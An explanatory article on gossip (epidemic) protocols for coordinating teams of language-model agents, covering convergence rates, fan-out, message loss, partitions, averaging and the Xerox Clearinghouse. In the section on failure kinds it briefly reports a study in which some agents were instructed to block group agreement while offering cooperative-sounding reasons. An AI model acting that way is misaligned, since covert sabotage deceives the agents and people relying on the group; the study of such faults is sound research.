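# Gossip Protocols for Coordinating AI Agents: Convergence Speed, Failure Tolerance and the Evidence from Distributed Systems

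## What gossip is and why it is proposed for AI agents

A gossip protocol spreads information through a group of computers or programs. Each member regularly picks a few others at random and exchanges what it holds with them, without a central planner (a single component that holds the overall state and assigns work). Engineers also call these epidemic protocols, because information spreads much as an infection does. Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989) gave the method its standard form in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*. They were working at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where they had to keep several hundred copies of a directory consistent. Companies have since built gossip into databases and into software that tracks which machines are running. Since 2025 a few researchers have proposed it for teams of language-model agents, programs in which a language model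 chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages.

### Four agents and one finding

Any member of such a group, whether a server, a process or an AI agent, is called a node. Suppose four agents are working on one codebase, and agent 1 finds that a library returns wrong dates. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025) uses a group of this size to show the mechanism. In round 1, agent 1 sends the finding to agents 2 and 3. In round 2, those two pass it on to agent 4. All four now have the finding, and no one had to track which agents still lacked it.

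A round is a period in which every node contacts its chosen peers once. The fan-out is the number of peers a node contacts per round, here two. The result depends on which peers the agents pick. Each agent chooses two of its three peers at random, so it passes over agent 4 one time in three. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all hold the finding when round 2 begins. If all three send it in that round, agent 4 still misses out with probability (1/3)³, or 1 in 27. After a third round the chance is 1 in 729. Gossip's guarantees are all probabilistic in this way, because the chance that an agent lacks the finding shrinks quickly but no single round is certain to reach every agent.

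Those odds are for push, where the caller sends its news. In a pull, the caller asks for the other node's news. If agent 4 pulls in round 2, it calls two of agents 1, 2 and 3, all of which have the finding, so it cannot miss. Push-pull does both in one call. The whole loop fits in a few lines:

```
once per round, at every node s:
    pick k peers at random from the membership list    (k = fan-out)
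    for each picked peer p:
        push:       if s has the newer version, p copies it
        pull:       if p has the newer version, s copies it
        push-pull:  whichever has the older version copies the newer
```

A node's membership list records which other nodes exist and which appear to be alive. In the version that Demers and colleagues described, k is one, and every value carries a timestamp that shows which copy is newer. A merge rule determines how a node combines its own state with what it receives. The simplest merge rule is to keep the newer copy, which makes late and repeated messages harmless. The convergence time, the number of rounds until every live node has an update, grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

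### Spreading a fact, tracking who is alive, agreeing on a decision

"Coordination" covers several jobs that need different mechanisms. The job in the example above is spreading a fact, which gossip does well because nothing goes wrong if the news about the library arrives late, twice or out of order.

Gossip can also track which nodes are alive. Each agent includes in its messages a list of the peers it has recently dealt with. If agent 3 stays silent for a set number of rounds, its peers mark it as suspect and spread that information by gossip. They also spread the news if it returns. The list can be wrong for a while because other agents can't tell a slow agent from a dead one. Habiba and Khan accept a small rate of such false alarms to avoid relying on a central monitor, whose crash would leave every agent without this information. That seems reasonable as long as a wrong entry only diverts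 some work, because the next message from the suspect corrects it.

Agreeing on one decision is different. Suppose agents 1 and 4 both see that a task is free, claim it in the same round and start work. Agent 1's claim reaches agent 2, agent 4's claim reaches agent 3, and a round or two later everyone has both claims. If the merge rule is that the earlier claim wins, with ties going to the lower-numbered agent, all four agents will then list the same owner. But by then both agents have done the work, and if the task was to email a customer, the customer has received two emails.

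A cleverer merge rule would not help. When agent 4 starts, it has the same information it would have if agent 1 had never made a claim, so any rule that lets it start when there is no rival claim also lets it start here. The same holds for agent 1, so both start. Waiting a few rounds first makes a clash rarer, but a broken network link can delay the rival claim for longer than any fixed wait.

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) states the general principle as a theorem. A program can run on many machines consistently and without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that adding to its input never removes anything from its output. For example, a machine that finds a circle of processes all waiting for one another can announce a deadlock at once, since nothing it learns later will undo the circle. But a machine that finds an object with no references to it cannot safely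 delete the object, because a reference may turn up on another machine. Among AI agents, "this library has a bug" is like the deadlock, while "nobody else has claimed this task" is like the unreferenced object, because it is a conclusion from absence that one late message can overturn.

*Complete CALM* (2026) points out that the original proof covered only programs in Datalog, a logic-based query language, running on one abstract model of a network. For language-model agents, the theorem is therefore only a guide to which jobs will cause trouble. The argument about the double claim does not depend on the theorem.

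The two agents need a way to collect permission before they start. One way is for each of the four agents to grant a task only once, and for a claim to require three grants. Any two sets of three out of four overlap, so two claims can never both succeed. If agents 1 and 4 collect two grants each, neither wins and they have to try again. Much of the complexity of real protocols comes from handling that case. Gossip can carry the grants from node to node, but the counting rule determines which claim succeeds. A simpler way is to put a lock on a shared list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses file locking so that two agents in a team cannot take the same task at the same moment.

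Habiba and Khan draw the same boundary. They recommend consensus algorithms or a central component for locks and for events that all agents must see in the same order. Yet one of their diagrams shows agents dividing up tasks by gossip, passing notices of claimed tasks from peer to peer. That can work where duplicated effort does little harm, as when two drones search the same field, but it is a poor way to decide which agent makes a payment.

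### Kinds of failure and kinds of promise

In a crash failure, a node stops and sends nothing more. If agent 2 crashes after round 1, agents 1 and 3 still hold the finding and keep sending it.

A Byzantine failure is worse, because the node keeps taking part and sends wrong or inconsistent messages. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) created such nodes by instructing some agents to block a group's agreement while giving cooperative-sounding reasons. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also counts weak but honest agents as Byzantine, which makes sense, since a confident wrong answer can mislead a group as well as a planted one can. The basic gossip loop has no defence against either, because it copies whatever is newer, even when that replaces true information with false.

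A partition is a network fault that splits live nodes into groups that cannot reach each other. If the link between agents 1 and 2 and agents 3 and 4 goes down, each pair keeps gossiping and marks the other as dead, and both pairs may hand out the same task. Once the link returns, gossip brings their records back into agreement. A lasting split can also occur while every link works. The course slides *Gossip Protocols* (Blanton, 2026) describe a variant in which each node lists only a few peers to save memory. The nodes may then happen to form two groups, with no node listing a peer from the other group, and those groups never find each other again. Blanton suggests either longer lists, which make such a split very unlikely, or a few well-known nodes that every node lists.

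Gossip provides eventual consistency, which means that all copies become the same if updates stop. It does not guarantee when this will happen or what anyone sees before then. Just after someone moves a printer, for example, one server may return its old address and another the new one. Demers and colleagues say that their sites can match fully only once all updating has stopped. In a busy group that may never happen, although at a reasonable rate of change most of what any one site holds is current.

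Consensus provides a stronger guarantee, that nodes will agree on one value, or one order of events, despite some failures. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50, and the group succeeds if all honest agents finish on the same number and at least one of them started with it. Classical theory guarantees that an algorithm can solve such problems when a group with B Byzantine nodes has at least 3B + 1 members, so a group of four can tolerate one saboteur.

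Agents that only discuss a decision get no such guarantee. Small Qwen3 models reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of runs, even with no saboteur present. The later paper *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found failures well inside the 3B + 1 bound, and restored agreement among fully connected agents by wrapping them in a classical filtering algorithm. So the rule that produces consensus probably belongs in ordinary code around the model, where a persuasive message cannot change it.

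### Gossip beside a planner, a shared store and a broadcast

The main alternatives to gossip for getting one fact to every agent are a planner that relays it, a store that every agent reads, and a broadcast in which the agent that found it contacts all the others directly. A plain broadcast takes one message per recipient. Demers and colleagues note that it can fail when message queues overflow, a destination stays unreachable for too long, or the sender's list of members is out of date. A reliable broadcast fixes this by having every node that receives the message resend it to all the others, which takes about n² messages for n nodes.

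Gossip falls in between. If each node forwards a new message once to k peers, the total is at most k times n messages, and k must grow roughly with the logarithm of n for the message to be likely to reach every node. Blanton therefore gives the total as a constant times n log n. The table shows this total for a thousand nodes, using the natural logarithm and leaving out the constant.

| Arrangement | Messages for one fact, 1,000 nodes | Delay | When one component fails |
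|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | about 1,000 | two steps, plus any queue at the planner | If the planner crashes, nobody assigns work |
| Shared store | one write and about 1,000 reads | until each node next reads | If the store crashes, everyone loses the shared state |
| Plain broadcast | about 1,000 | one step | If the sender crashes midway, some nodes never get the fact |
| Reliable broadcast | about 1,000,000 | one or two steps | The surviving nodes still pass the fact to one another |
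| Gossip | about 7,000 | about 17 rounds with push and a fan-out of one | The rest carry on, with a small chance that a node misses the fact |

Other methods can be faster or send fewer messages, but gossip spreads the load evenly and does not depend on any particular node surviving. A planner serving a thousand agents sends nearly a thousand messages itself, while a gossiping node sends k per round however large the group is. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, wrote in *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* that once one peer has a message it is almost impossible to stop it spreading, and that a demonstration he often gave kept working with 90% of messages lost. A demonstration is weaker evidence than a measured deployment, but the result makes sense because each node has many chances to receive the same message.

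Gossip loses its advantage in small groups. Even with lucky choices of peers, the four agents used four messages over two rounds, while a plain broadcast would have used three messages in one step. Duplicate messages are also a greater burden when the node is a language model, because they use up tokens and space in its context window unless ordinary software removes them first.

The planner and the store have weaknesses that do not show in a message count. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that a planner with fixed assignments leaves the whole team waiting for its slowest member. However, it needs only about n channels for n agents, against up to n² when all agents talk to each other directly. A store depends on agents using it correctly. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when Cursor, which makes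 coding tools, had agents of equal status claim tasks through a shared file with locks, some held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A store can survive the loss of a machine if its operator keeps several copies, but those copies then need consensus to stay in step.

### Why the question arises now

Companies now run language-model agents in teams of dozens to hundreds, and sometimes more, usually under a planner. Cursor moved to planners and workers after coordinating its agents with locks failed. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one lead directed 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through a single database. Such teams concentrate risk in the planner and the database. Habiba and Khan add that the two common standards for connecting agents,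 Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for tools and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, provide no way to recover when an agent fails and expect someone to register tools and peers in advance. They propose gossip as an extra layer beneath those standards, and *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for a similar hybrid.

Their claim that central components do not scale is open to doubt, since one database served a thousand agents in the run that Martin and colleagues describe. Current models may also be poorly suited to flat groups. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The case for gossip is probably stronger in groups that no single operator runs,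 such as agents belonging to several companies, where nobody can supply a planner or database that the others would all accept.

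## How convergence time grows with the number of nodes and the fan-out

A short calculation on a simplified network gives about 17 rounds for push gossip with a fan-out of one to reach a thousand nodes, and about 34 rounds to reach a million. In this network, every node can call every other, all nodes act in step, and one node starts with the news. In each round, every node that has the news calls one node picked uniformly at random and passes it on. Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues (2000) named this the random phone call model in *Randomized Rumor Spreading*. Real networks break all of these assumptions to some degree, and dropping them changes the numbers, sometimes by a lot.

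### Doubling, then mopping up

At first nearly every call reaches a node that lacks the news, so the number of informed nodes nearly doubles each round. Doubling from one node to n takes log₂ n rounds, or about 10 for a thousand nodes.

Near the end almost every node is calling, but the few that still lack the news have to wait for a call to land on them. With n calls in a round, the chance that all of them miss a particular node is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 1/e, which is 37%. Each round therefore divides the number of uninformed nodes by about 2.7, and it takes about ln n rounds to bring that number from n down to one. For a thousand nodes that is another 7 rounds, so

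```
convergence time of push  ≈  log₂ n + ln n
      1,000 nodes:   10.0 +  6.9  =  16.9 rounds
  1,000,000 nodes:   19.9 + 13.8  =  33.7 rounds
```

For a thousand nodes, calculating the averages round by round gives about 31 informed nodes after round 5, 560 after round 10, 950 after round 13 and all but one after round 17.

The two phases overlap in the middle, where many calls already land on informed nodes. Doerr and Kostrygin (2023) proved in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* that this overlap adds only a constant number of rounds, however large the group. The share of wasted calls roughly doubles each round while the news is spreading, so nearly all the waste falls in the last few rounds of growth. Boris Pittel had shown in 1987 that the total number of rounds almost surely stays close to log₂ n + ln n. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (2020) gives the precise form.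 For any function f that grows without limit, however slowly, the probability that the gap exceeds f(n) goes to zero as n grows.

Later work also determined the constant. According to *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (2021), the average number of rounds for push is log₂ n + ln n + 1.182, or about 18 for a thousand nodes and 35 for a million. In the simulations in *Quasirandom Rumor Spreading* (2010), fully connected groups of 4,096 nodes took 21.5 rounds on average, which matches the formula.

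An operator usually cares more about the slow runs than about the average. Doerr and Kostrygin proved that the chance of taking r rounds more than the average falls exponentially with r. For push, each extra round divides the expected number of uninformed nodes by 2.7, so a thousand-node group that runs for 24 rounds leaves any node uninformed in fewer than one run in a thousand.

### What a larger fan-out buys

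If each informed node calls f peers per round, the number of informed nodes grows by a factor of f + 1 instead of 2, and the chance that an uninformed node receives no call in a late round drops from 1/e to e⁻ᶠ. Convergence then takes log₍f₊₁₎(n) + ln(n)/f rounds, which Doerr and Kostrygin proved up to a constant. Their result also holds when the fan-out varies randomly between nodes and rounds, as long as its average and variance stay bounded and each node calls different peers within a round.

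| Fan-out | Rounds, 1,000 nodes | Rounds, 1,000,000 nodes | Messages per round near the end, 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 33.7 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 10,000 |

Raising the fan-out from one peer to three more than halves the convergence time, but raising it from five to ten saves less than two rounds in a group of a thousand nodes.

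The total number of messages barely changes with fan-out. A push message to a random target misses any particular node with probability 1 − 1/n, so after M messages that node is still uninformed with probability about e^(−M/n), whether the group sent them over seventeen rounds or four. To reduce the expected number of uninformed nodes to one, M must reach n ln n, which is about 6,900 for a thousand nodes. Karp and colleagues note that every push variant in the original Xerox work behaves this way.

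A larger fan-out speeds up convergence but sends more messages in each round, so stopping late wastes more of them. One unnecessary round sends 10,000 messages at a fan-out of ten and 1,000 at a fan-out of one. At either fan-out, the average node receives about seven copies of the news but needs only one.

### Forwarding only once

Nodes in the basic loop keep sending until something stops them. Under a simpler rule, each node forwards a message only once, to k random peers, when it first arrives. Kermarrec, Massoulié and Ganesh (2003), in *Probabilistic Reliable Dissemination in Large-Scale Systems*, worked out how large k must be for every node to get the message.

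They draw an arrow from each node to the peers it would forward to. The message reaches everyone if a path of arrows leads from the source to every other node. Suppose the average fan-out is ln n + c. A node with no arrow pointing at it can never receive the message, and the chance of that is about e^(−ln n − c), which equals e⁻ᶜ/n. Across n nodes, the expected number cut off in this way is e⁻ᶜ, and since the nodes are cut off independently of one another, the chance that there are none is

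```
P(everyone receives the message)  →  exp(−e⁻ᶜ)     for fan-out ln n + c
```

This argument shows only that the probability of success can't be higher than that. Most of the proof shows that, in a large group, almost all failures come from single nodes with no incoming arrow.

For a thousand nodes ln n is 6.9, and the formula gives a sharp threshold around that fan-out. Complete delivery almost never happens with a fan-out of 5, but it happens about 40% of the time with 7, 96% with 10 and 99.9% with 14. Failures at low fan-out mostly miss only a few nodes. With a fan-out of 5, about 993 of the thousand nodes still receive the message on average, provided the spread doesn't die in its first steps. A fan-out of 5 may therefore be enough for an application that needs to reach nearly every node, but not for one that needs to reach all of them.

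The theorem is exact only in the limit of large n, and it assumes that each node picks its targets uniformly at random from the group. A node does not need the full membership list, because a short random list also works. When the group grows by a factor of e, the fan-out needs to rise by one.

If links lose a fraction ε of messages, dividing the fan-out by 1 − ε restores the original probability of success. If only n′ of the n nodes are still running, the fan-out has to be (n/n′)(ln n′ + c), because some of each node's targets are down. With half of a thousand nodes down, a 99.9% chance of success requires a fan-out of about 26.

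Kermarrec and colleagues checked this in simulation, with 100 runs for each setting. In a group of 10,000 nodes with a fan-out of 13, every run without failures reached all nodes. Once more than 20% of the nodes had failed, the share of runs that reached every surviving node dropped substantially, but even with half the nodes down, each message still reached close to 100% of the survivors. This matches the formula, which predicts about seven or eight missed nodes among 5,000 survivors.

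### Why pull finishes faster

Push is slow at the end because informed nodes call others at random and rarely reach the last uninformed ones. In pull, the uninformed nodes make the calls. If a share u of the group lacks the news, each uninformed node has probability u of calling another uninformed node and staying uninformed. The uninformed share therefore goes from u to u² each round. Starting with 500 uninformed nodes out of a thousand, the next rounds leave about 250, 63, 4 and then almost certainly none. This final phase takes about log₂(ln n) rounds, which is under four even for a million nodes, while push needs 14.

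Pull is slower than push at the start. While only one node has the news, there is a 37% chance each round that no node calls it and the news doesn't spread. Push-pull avoids both this slow start and push's slow finish. Early on, an informed node makes one call and receives one on average, so the number of informed nodes triples each round. Near the end, the pulls square the uninformed share each round. The total is log₃ n + log₂(ln n) plus a constant, or about 9 rounds for a thousand nodes and 16 for a million.

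Karp and colleagues proved that push-pull also needs fewer transmissions than push, on the order of n log log n rather than n log n. They count only transmissions that carry the update, because they assume that nodes in a busy system call one another every round anyway, which spreads the overhead of each call across many updates. That assumption fails when updates are rare, because nodes still have to call one another to check for them.

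Keeping the message count low also depends on when nodes stop sending. In the simplest version, each message includes the age of the news, and nodes stop sending it when the age passes a limit. Setting the limit a fixed percentage too low leaves a constant share of the group uninformed, and setting it too high brings the message count back to the order of n log n. A more robust version gives each node a counter, which goes up when most of the copies the node receives in a round come from nodes whose counters are at least as high. A high counter suggests that the news is already widespread, so the node sends it for only a few more rounds.

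They also argued that no algorithm could finish in a logarithmic number of rounds with a number of messages proportional to n. Mercier, Hayez and Matos (2017), in *Optimal epidemic dissemination*, contradicted that bound with a method that takes on the order of ln n rounds and only slightly more than n messages. It spreads the news first by push and then by pull. Pull can keep the number of messages this low because a node that asks only while it lacks the news never receives a copy it doesn't need. *Breaking the log n barrier on rumor spreading* (2015) cuts the number of rounds to the order of √(log n) by letting nodes call addresses they learned from earlier partners. In a group of a thousand nodes, this can't save many rounds, since push-pull already finishes in about nine.

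All the pull results assume that a node can answer any number of calls in one round, which is a more serious limit, at least for AI agents. Doerr and Kostrygin analyzed the case where a node can answer only one call per round, chosen at random. Push-pull then takes about 12 rounds for a thousand nodes and 24 for a million, and the last nodes no longer get the news quickly. Late in the spread, nearly every node has the news and keeps pushing it, and these useless calls crowd out the pulls of the few nodes that still need it. To fix this, informed nodes can stop making calls once the news reaches a certain age and only answer them. A language-model agent that handles one message at a time is close to the one-call case, unless ordinary software answers for it.

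### Lost messages and crashed peers

Suppose each call succeeds independently with probability q, and the sender cannot tell which calls failed. Early in the spread, each informed node informs q new nodes per round on average, so the number of informed nodes grows by a factor of 1 + q. Late in the spread, an uninformed node receives no successful call in a given round with probability e^(−q). Push then takes log_(1+q)(n) + ln(n)/q rounds. Doerr, Huber and Levavi (2010) showed in *Strong Robustness of Randomized Rumor Spreading Protocols* that push cannot be faster than this to leading order, and Doerr and Kostrygin later proved the formula correct up to a constant.

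In the table, ln n / ln(1 + q) equals log n to base 1 + q. The figures are for a thousand nodes and leave out the constant.

| | No loss | Rounds | Calls succeed with probability q | Rounds at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | log₂ n + ln n | 16.9 | ln n / ln(1 + q) + ln n / q | 30.9 |
| Pull | log₂ n + log₂(ln n) | 12.8 | ln n / ln(1 + q) + ln n / ln(1/(1 − q)) | 27.0 |
| Push-pull | log₃ n + log₂(ln n) | 9.1 | ln n / ln(1 + 2q) + ln n / (q + ln(1/(1 − q))) | 15.8 |

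Losing half of all messages multiplies push's convergence time by 1.83. The final phase, when push reaches the last uninformed nodes, takes exactly twice as long. The growth phase takes less than twice as long, because two rounds of growth by 1.5 multiply the number of informed nodes by 2.25, while one round without loss only doubles it. Simulations on 4,096 nodes gave a slowdown of between 1.8 and 1.9 times. At 90% loss, the level in Werner Vogels's demonstration, push still reaches a thousand nodes but takes about 142 rounds.

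Pull loses more of its advantage than push does when calls are unreliable. If each call succeeds with probability q, an uninformed node stays uninformed with probability at least 1 − q in each round, however many nodes have the news. The uninformed fraction therefore shrinks by a constant factor each round instead of squaring. Push-pull is still the fastest of the three at q = 0.5, but its message count returns to the order of n log n.

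When all nodes act in step, losing half the messages slightly less than doubles the time of the growth phase. When each node instead contacts a peer at random moments, about once per unit of time, push takes 2 ln(n)/q, where q is the probability that a message gets through, according to *Asynchronous Rumor Spreading on Random Graphs* (2016). The same loss then exactly doubles the total time. This is probably the better estimate for real systems, which rarely share a clock. Without loss, push with random timing is also slightly faster than push in step, taking about 14 time units for a thousand nodes, because a node can pass on a message without waiting for the next round.

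Crashed peers have nearly the same effect as lost messages. If 300 of a thousand nodes have crashed and the others still list them, 30% of all calls fail. The remaining 700 nodes then behave like a group of 700 with q = 0.7, and push takes about 22 rounds. Once the survivors remove the dead nodes from their lists, q returns to 1. This is a practical reason to pair gossip with a failure detector, which decides which nodes to treat as dead. Karp and colleagues contrast this gradual slowing with what happens in a fixed, sparse network, where a single crash can cut off a large part of the group.

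The comparison does not cover the case where the first node crashes before its first call gets through. The news is then lost, whatever the fan-out.

### Partitions

The formula for lossy calls assumes that each call fails independently, but in a partition every call between the two sides fails. Suppose a thousand nodes split into two halves and the news starts in one of them. About half of the calls made there go to the other half and fail, so the news spreads within the first half as it would with q = 0.5, taking about 28 rounds. The other half gets nothing for as long as the partition lasts.

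When the link returns, one successful call across it is enough to start the information spreading on the other side, and usually many calls get through. If all 500 informed nodes are still pushing, about 250 calls cross in the first round and the rest of the group catches up in about eight rounds. But if they stopped sending while the link was down, reconnecting the halves does not restart the spread. The group then needs a slower background process that compares complete records between pairs of nodes, which Xerox eventually relied on.

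### When nodes cannot call everyone

In practice, nodes often call only certain neighbours, and the pattern of links can affect convergence time far more than the fan-out does. In a ring, each node has two neighbours, so the news can only spread from the two ends of the informed stretch. In push, the node at each end calls outward half the time, so about one more node learns the news each round. A thousand nodes therefore take about a thousand rounds, compared with about 17 when any node can call any other.

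A star, with one hub linked to every other node, is worse for push. Only the hub can inform the others, and because it picks them at random, it often calls nodes that already have the news. Doerr and colleagues point out that it needs on the order of n log n rounds, or about 7,000 for a thousand nodes. If the hub worked down a list, it would finish in 999. Pull takes one round once the hub has the news, but only if the hub can answer 999 calls at once, which is the usual difficulty with a central planner.

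The standard measure of how well a network is connected is its conductance, φ. Take any set of nodes with at most half of all the link ends, and divide the number of links leaving the set by the number of link ends inside it. The smallest value over all such sets is φ. A low φ means that some part of the network has few links to the rest for its size. Giakkoupis (2011), in *Tight bounds for rumor spreading in graphs of a given conductance*, proved that push-pull finishes within the order of log(n)/φ rounds on any network, with high probability, and that some networks take that long.

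Some networks converge much faster than the conductance bound of log(n)/φ suggests. Take two groups of 500 nodes, each fully connected inside, with one link between them. The two nodes at the ends of that link each call across it once in 500 rounds on average, so the news takes about 250 rounds to cross and a few more to spread. Conductance here is about 1/250,000, which puts log(n)/φ above a million. Vertex expansion, written α, counts outside neighbours instead of links. *How to Discreetly Spread a Rumor in a Crowd* (2016) cites a bound for it of the order of log²(n)/α, which comes to tens of thousands of rounds in this example, closer but still far too high. Doerr and Kostrygin remark that no known measure captures very well how suited a network is to gossip. Operators would probably find it more useful to count the calls that cross the network's weakest point in each round.

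By that count, fifty links between different pairs of nodes would cut the wait in the example from 250 rounds to about five. Kermarrec and colleagues designed a clustered version of their forward-once protocol around this effect. If n nodes are divided into N clusters, and on average each node has k targets inside its own cluster and each cluster has f outside links, every node receives the message with probability at least exp(−n·e⁻ᵏ − N·e⁻ᶠ). They simulated 10,000 nodes in 100 clusters with k = 13 and f = 7, which gives a probability of at least 89%. The busiest network link carried 926 copies of a message, compared with 12,800 without clusters. However, delivery began to suffer at lower failure rates than in the unclustered version, because a whole cluster could miss the message when the few nodes holding its outside links crashed.

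On sparse networks, push still takes a logarithmic number of rounds if the links are random and reasonably numerous. It gets slower and less predictable when there are barely enough links to connect everyone. In the simulations in *Quasirandom Rumor Spreading*, such networks took 43 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 12. When each node started at a random place in its list of neighbours and then worked through the list in order, the average fell to 24 and the standard deviation to 2. On networks with a few heavily connected hubs, push needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of n. Push-pull stays logarithmic on these networks because minor nodes often call a hub, even though the hub rarely calls any particular one of them.

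Gossip can spread quickly over a disconnected network if the links keep changing. Doerr and Kostrygin analysed push on a network that is redrawn at random every round, with each node having one neighbour on average. In each round about 37% of the nodes have no neighbour, and the network is never connected. A message still reaches a thousand nodes in about 25 rounds, the same as on a complete network where 37% of calls fail. Partitions are so damaging because the same links stay broken from one round to the next.

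### Computing an average

In everything so far, nodes copy a fact that some node already has. A group may also need a number that no node has, such as the average length of its members' task queues. Keeping the newest copy is no help there. The simplest gossip method is for two nodes to meet and both replace their values with the average of the two. Take four agents with 8, 4, 0 and 0 tasks, where the true average is 3:

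```
start                  8   4   0   0
agents 1 and 3 meet    4   4   4   0
agents 2 and 4 meet    4   2   4   2
agents 1 and 2 meet    3   3   4   2
agents 3 and 4 meet    3   3   3   3
```

Every meeting leaves the total at 12, so the only value on which all four can settle is 3. Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, worked out how long this takes on any connected network. They write one meeting as a matrix W that multiplies the list of values, and take the average matrix E[W] over all the meetings that could happen next. Its largest eigenvalue is always 1, which corresponds to the average that never changes. The second largest, λ₂, shows how slowly the most stubborn pattern of disagreement fades. In the form given by Dimakis, Kar and colleagues (2010), in *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing*,

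```
meetings needed  ≤  3 ln(1/ε) / (1 − λ₂)
```

For any starting values, after that many meetings the error relative to the size of those values is below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. There is also a lower bound of the same order. The theorem assumes that nodes choose partners independently each time, with fixed probabilities, and that both nodes in a meeting update together.

When every node can meet every other, 1 − λ₂ is 1/n. A thousand nodes then need at most about 13,800 meetings to get within 1%, or about 14 started by each node, which is comparable to what push needs to spread a single fact. On a square grid, the number of messages grows as n². Dimakis and colleagues observe that this is as many as if every node flooded its value to all the others, whereas adding the values up along a tree of links takes a number of messages proportional to n. Keeping such a tree intact while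 nodes come and go takes extra work, but they consider n² a large number of messages to send in exchange for fault tolerance. When the network is partitioned, λ₂ equals 1 because a difference between the two sides never fades, so the bound becomes infinite. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) notes the same breakdown for disconnected networks.

Meetings between nodes need two-way contact, but push-sum, introduced by Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003) in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, needs only one-way messages. Each node keeps a sum s, which starts as its own value, and a weight w, which starts at 1. In each round it sends half of both to a random peer and adds whatever it receives to the half it kept. Its estimate of the average is s/w. The same method can compute other quantities from different starting weights. For example, if every node starts with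 s = 1 and only one has w = 1 while the others have w = 0, the estimates converge to the number of nodes.

Suppose agent 1 has 8 tasks and agent 2 has 4, so the average is 6. Agent 1 sends half of its pair (8, 1) to agent 2, which then holds (8, 1.5), an estimate of 5.3. Agent 2 sends half of that back, and agent 1 then holds (8, 1.25), an estimate of 6.4. The sums always add up to 12 and the weights to 2, which engineers call conservation of mass, so the estimates close in on 6.

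If agent 1's first message is lost, though, 4 tasks and half a unit of weight disappear, because agent 1 has already halved its pair. The remaining totals are 8 and 1.5, and both agents will settle on 5.3. In *Push sum with transmission failures*, Gerencsér and Hendrickx (2015) proved that, in general, nodes with undetected losses still agree exponentially fast, but on a random weighted mixture of the starting values instead of the average. The nodes can't tell from their agreement that the number is wrong. Lost messages therefore change the result of averaging, whereas they only delay the spread of a fact.

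Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke assumed that a sender can tell when a message has not arrived and can then take back the half of its mass that it sent. Jesus, Baquero and Almeida (2010), in *Dependability in Aggregation by Averaging*, call this assumption very unrealistic. Acknowledgements can also be lost, and no protocol over unreliable links can make both sides certain whether a message arrived. A crash also removes whatever mass the node was holding. Two-way averaging can also get the total wrong. If the reply is lost, one node has updated and the other has not. Even with no losses, a third node's message arriving during an exchange can change the total.

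A simpler one-way method gives up exactness. The receiver moves halfway towards the value it receives, and the sender changes nothing. If every message is equally likely to be lost, losses only slow this method down, but its final value can be off even when no message is lost. In Gerencsér and Hendrickx's simulations with five nodes, push-sum reached the same accuracy faster unless the loss rate was extremely high. To recover from lost messages, each node can send each neighbour the running total of everything it has ever sent to that neighbour. The receiver adds only the difference from the last total it saw, so the next message to arrive makes up for the missing ones. Each node needs an identifier and some memory for every neighbour.

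## Xerox's Clearinghouse: the first large gossip deployment

In early 1986 Xerox's internal network had serious performance problems, and many of them came from its directory, the Clearinghouse. The network joined several hundred Ethernets (local office networks) through gateways and phone lines, and a packet from Japan to Europe could cross 14 gateways and 7 phone lines. The Clearinghouse turned a name such as "Printer 1" into a machine address and checked passwords at login. It grouped its entries into domains, typically one for each building or city. Any number of servers could hold a copy of a domain, and Xerox kept several domains on all of its several hundred servers.

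*The Clearinghouse*, an earlier account of the design, explains that copies let a nearby server answer faster and let another server take over when one is down. But an update then has to reach every copy. Xerox's *Clearinghouse Service* (1986), a manual for administrators, recommends two to five copies of a domain, because more would fill disks and add to the work of spreading updates. It also warns that a new password could take up to two days to reach every copy. Xerox's own network far exceeded the recommended number of copies.

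### 90,000 messages a night

Demers and colleagues studied direct mail and anti-entropy, which the Clearinghouse already used to spread updates, and rumour mongering as a replacement for direct mail. In rumour mongering, an update is "hot" at a server while that server is still spreading it.

```
direct mail:       when an entry changes at server s,
                       s mails the new value and its timestamp to every other server

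anti-entropy:      once per period, every server s
                       picks another server p at random
                       compares its whole database with p's
                       and the newer version of each entry wins

rumour mongering:  once per round, every server s with a hot update
                       picks another server p at random and sends it the update
                       if p lacked the update, it becomes hot at p too
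                       if p already had it, s stops sending with probability 1/k
```

All three depend on the timestamps. If one server's clock runs fast, its entries beat genuinely newer ones from elsewhere.

Direct mail is quick but loses some updates. In Grapevine, an earlier Xerox system, administrators found and fixed the losses by hand, which worked for a few tens of servers. Grapevine's designers expected that approach to fail in a larger network and proposed anti-entropy to repair the losses automatically. They never built it, but the Clearinghouse adopted the design almost unchanged. Each server was supposed to run anti-entropy on each of its domains once a night, between midnight and 6 a.m., but the network was often too busy for them to finish in time.

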